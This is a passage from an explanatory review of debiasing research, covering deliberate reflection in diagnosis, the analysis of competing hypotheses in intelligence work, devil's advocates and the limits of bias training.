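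The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Multiplying the first two rows of the table shows that roughly 28% of the seminar students and 23% of the others found the second diagnosis. Sherbino and colleagues calculate that they had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 20 percentage points or larger. They also did not assign students at random.

They suggest that the seminar didn't help because it was designed to interrupt snap judgements, and beginners already reason slowly and consciously. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more. They also concede that one session may not be enough to change a habit three weeks later. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because their earlier pilot study found no benefit even when students took the test immediately.

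O'Sullivan and Schofield, in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial with online cases between January 2017 and September 2018. A review by the Australian health service Monash Health (2019), apparently describing this trial, reports that the tool had no measurable effect on bias, but that clinicians' reasoning seemed better in interviews where they thought aloud. These mixed results are a reason for caution about the software experiments, because Borowa and colleagues judged the workshop entirely by what people said while thinking aloud.

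Some results are favourable. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) describes a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases and debiasing did significantly better than a control group on five medical cases. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not fully randomise who received the training. They also built the cases around common biases, which made the lesson easier to apply than it would be on a ward.

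*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Norman also worked on the McMaster trial, so this opinion is not fully independent. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023) instead calls the evidence mixed.

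### Structured reflection on a case

The medical method most like the complete procedure is deliberate reflection, which the psychologist Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps. Doctors read a case and write down their first diagnosis. They list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect if it were right but don't see. Then they name alternative diagnoses and make the same lists for each. In some versions they finish by rating how likely each diagnosis is.

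Doctors therefore have to name alternatives and also look for evidence against the diagnosis they favour. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) argues that considering several diagnoses at the start may be enough to weaken anchoring, but that reducing confirmation bias often requires a deliberate search for contrary evidence. This fits the doubt about whether a prompt to list options can reduce confirmation bias by itself.

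In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and her colleagues tested the method on residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. The residents saw some cases, then diagnosed new ones that looked similar but had a different cause. Second-year residents who answered quickly tended to mistake the new cases for the earlier ones. When they went back and reflected, they corrected some of these mistakes. Reflection also improved first-year residents' accuracy.

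Two reviews cited in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* rank deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnosis. But the benefit seems to depend on what people already know. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, reflection made residents more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. The review adds that the residents may have benefited from the extra time rather than from reduced bias.

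The doctors in these experiments were told when to reflect, so this is a fair test of a hospital form that requires an alternative diagnosis and the evidence against the first diagnosis. The experiments can't show what doctors do weeks after a course, without a form to fill in.

The same review describes one case in which hospital doctors used a guided reflection tool to examine why patients had come back after discharge. They changed how they planned discharges, and fewer of their patients returned within 30 days. Most research on debiasing lacks this kind of outcome. However, the doctors were studying past cases to improve a routine, not questioning a decision they were about to make, and readmissions can fall for other reasons.

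### Analysing competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have to decide which of several explanations fits incomplete evidence. To stop them from favouring their first guess, Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out its eight steps:

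1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, mark whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
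5. Add up the inconsistent marks in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is and why the others lost.
8. Write down future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The fifth step is unusual because analysts ignore all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. As in Wason's number puzzle, supporting evidence may fit several hypotheses, but one solid contradiction can eliminate one of them.

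Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to attend a half-day course on the method and then use it. The rest had no training until afterwards. All 50 worked on an invented problem about a captured man who belonged to one of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages. They also knew what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic.

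That is enough information to calculate the answer. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, the chance that a member matches all 12 facts is the product of the 12 separate chances. About 9.27 in a million Acanda would match them all, 4.12 in a million Bango, 8.54 in a million Conda and 3.80 in a million Dengo. Multiplying each figure by the tribe's share of the population gives 0.46, 0.82, 2.56 and 1.71. The probability that the man is Conda is therefore

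2.56 / (0.46 + 0.82 + 2.56 + 1.71) = 46%.

| Tribe | Share of population | Facts that fewer than half its members match | Probability, ignoring population shares | Probability, using them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who ignores the population shares will choose Acanda, the smallest tribe, even after weighing all 12 facts perfectly. The eight steps don't mention these shares, which psychologists call base rates. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

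Counting inconsistencies does no better. If an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe when fewer than half its members match it, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five marks each, and Dengo comes last with seven, although it is the second most likely. Counting double for facts that only 10% of a tribe match adds two marks to every tribe, so the tie remains. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 trained analysts gave at least two tribes the same rank, as did 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four. Dhami and colleagues attributed the ties partly to analysts replacing exact percentages with a few broad grades.

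Conda was chosen by 9 of 25 trained analysts and by 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate than the trained group's and more coherent, meaning that they came closer to obeying rules such as adding up to 100%.

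The trained analysts improved in some ways. More considered which facts were useful for telling the tribes apart (20 against 8), and more checked whether their conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption (15 against 1). But they often departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 counted inconsistent evidence alone, as the fifth step requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides, which is arguably better reasoning because it uses all the evidence. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

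The untrained analysts also showed little of the bias that the method is supposed to reduce. Only four of them relied solely on evidence that fitted a hypothesis. Part of the reason may be their instructions, which told them to consider how likely all the hypotheses were and to explain why they rejected the others. The experiment therefore compares a long procedure with a short reminder to consider alternatives, and analysts given only the reminder did about as well.

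The study also provides little evidence on whether people think of good alternatives, because the question named the four tribes for all the analysts. In real intelligence work, the true explanation may be missing from the list. Because the method didn't help with a tidy problem, Dhami and colleagues doubt that it would do better on messier ones. That doubt is reasonable for the table and the counting, but the instruction to list every hypothesis could matter more when nobody has supplied the hypotheses.

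Some earlier evidence supports the method. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Lehner and others in which the method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience as analysts, but not among those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. The study had only 24 participants.

### Managers, devil's advocates and training

The leader of a management team can also appoint one person as devil's advocate, to argue against the favoured plan whatever their own view. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk concluded that this kind of critique generally led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone.

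A devil's advocate lists a plan's drawbacks on behalf of everyone else. Someone who didn't write the plan has less reason to protect it, but the people who did may treat the objections as a performance, and they never have to look for faults themselves. In a premortem everyone has to produce a criticism, so nobody can dismiss the criticism as one person's role.

Other experiments have also tested managers, but usually minutes after giving them an instruction, as with the public employees who gave two reasons why a number was wrong and the programme managers who did a premortem on the torpedo. These results show that managers can use the prompts when asked.

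The Challenger case comes closer to testing whether they would do so without being asked, because the students who did better after their training did not know that the training and the case were connected. Few other debiasing studies have tested people on a realistic problem without reminding them of the lesson.

Even so, the case was an exercise with a known trap, and it rewarded looking for evidence against the first hypothesis. At work, a manager may face one decision distorted by confirmation bias, another by an optimistic schedule, and ten that need no correction. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since participants were trained in timetable order rather than at random. Scopelliti co-wrote both this study and the review that presents it as evidence for training.

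The students also learned more than a short list of prompts. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Morewedge and others in which a single session with a computer game reduced several biases for up to three months. Players first made biased choices in the game, then got an explanation, examples, more practice and feedback on their own mistakes. If lasting improvement depends on the practice and feedback, an organisation that only hands out the three prompts shouldn't expect the same result.

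### Why lessons seldom carry over to work

Someone can be good at using a prompt and still fail to notice when to use it. Aczel and colleagues tried to teach students to notice. They randomly assigned 154 university students to a three-hour course, to a course that only raised awareness of biases, or to no course. In the full course, students compared examples that looked different until they found the shared mistake. They recalled occasions when they had made that mistake, learned a way to avoid it, and predicted when they would next need that method. The course covered ten biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and the planning fallacy. Four weeks later, the students who took it did better only on problems that tested statistical principles.

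In 1991 Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught people a statistical rule using examples from one subject, then tested them on that subject and another. Fasolo and colleagues cite the study as a sign that training carries over to unrelated problems. Aczel and colleagues add that this was true immediately after the lesson, but that two weeks later people did better on the subject they had practised. If the same is true of the three prompts, software designers who practise them on decisions about databases may later forget to use them when choosing a supplier.

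People may also have no sign that something has misled them. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Mamede and her colleagues asked 38 residents to read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be a different study, the residents diagnosed several cases. Their average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. A doctor who uses reflection only when she suspects bias would have had no reason to use it on these cases.

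Fasolo and colleagues report that training worked less well on people who believed themselves less biased than others, although this belief is a poor indicator of how biased they are. According to Dhami and colleagues, researchers found in 2007 that army intelligence officers resisted using the method of analysing competing hypotheses, even after training and repeated instructions.

When prompts are printed on a form, people don't have to notice when they need them. King and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a redesigned hospital prescription chart, a study that Fasolo and colleagues include in their review. The chart added a checklist and warnings, and also changed the layout and default entries. These changes were tested together, so it's unclear how much the checklist contributed. The study was also small, with only 29 doctors.

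A form that requires alternatives for every decision takes time to fill in. If a doctor sees 24 patients in a day and full reflection takes five minutes for each, that adds two hours to the day, mostly spent confirming diagnoses that were already right. The doctors Steven Pauker and John Wong raised this objection in an editorial about the 2010 experiment with residents. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), they argued that doctors must use reflection selectively, and that nobody had explained how to recognise the cases that need it.

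The time a doctor takes is a poor guide to which cases need reflection. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 to reach a wrong one. Hard cases probably take longer and produce more errors, so the figures don't mean that hurrying helps, but they do mean that a quick answer is not a sign of error. The researchers also tried to induce availability bias with Mamede's method and failed, so the bias that reflection is meant to correct doesn't always appear.

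Organisations may find it easier to choose which decisions need a list of alternatives, drawbacks and risks by what is at stake. A company could require the list for any purchase above a certain sum, or for any choice that would be expensive to reverse. This rule would miss some biased decisions, but people could follow it without detecting their own bias.

Prompts also can't supply facts a person never knew. If the commuter has never heard of a timing belt, thinking about what might go wrong won't put it on her list. Reflection may have harmed the medical students for a similar reason, because someone who knows little about the alternatives can talk themselves out of a correct first answer.

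Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to reduce this bias by increasing physicians' knowledge. They gave 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals two hours of practice on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents listed findings for and against several diagnoses, identified the findings that best distinguished the diseases, and compared their answers with those of experts. A week later they read a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed new cases that looked like one or the other but had different causes.

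On cases resembling the disease they had just read about, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for those who had practised on the other group. The benefit lasted a week without a reminder. However, practising on diarrhoea did not better protect residents against a misleading case of hepatitis. On cases that were not misleading, the relevant practice gave no reliable advantage (0.41 against 0.36).

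The exercise included most of what the three prompts cover, but the residents also learned from experts which findings they had overlooked. The commuter could do something similar by listing the car's risks herself and then asking a mechanic what she missed. This would teach her about buying cars, but not about unrelated decisions such as choosing a pension.
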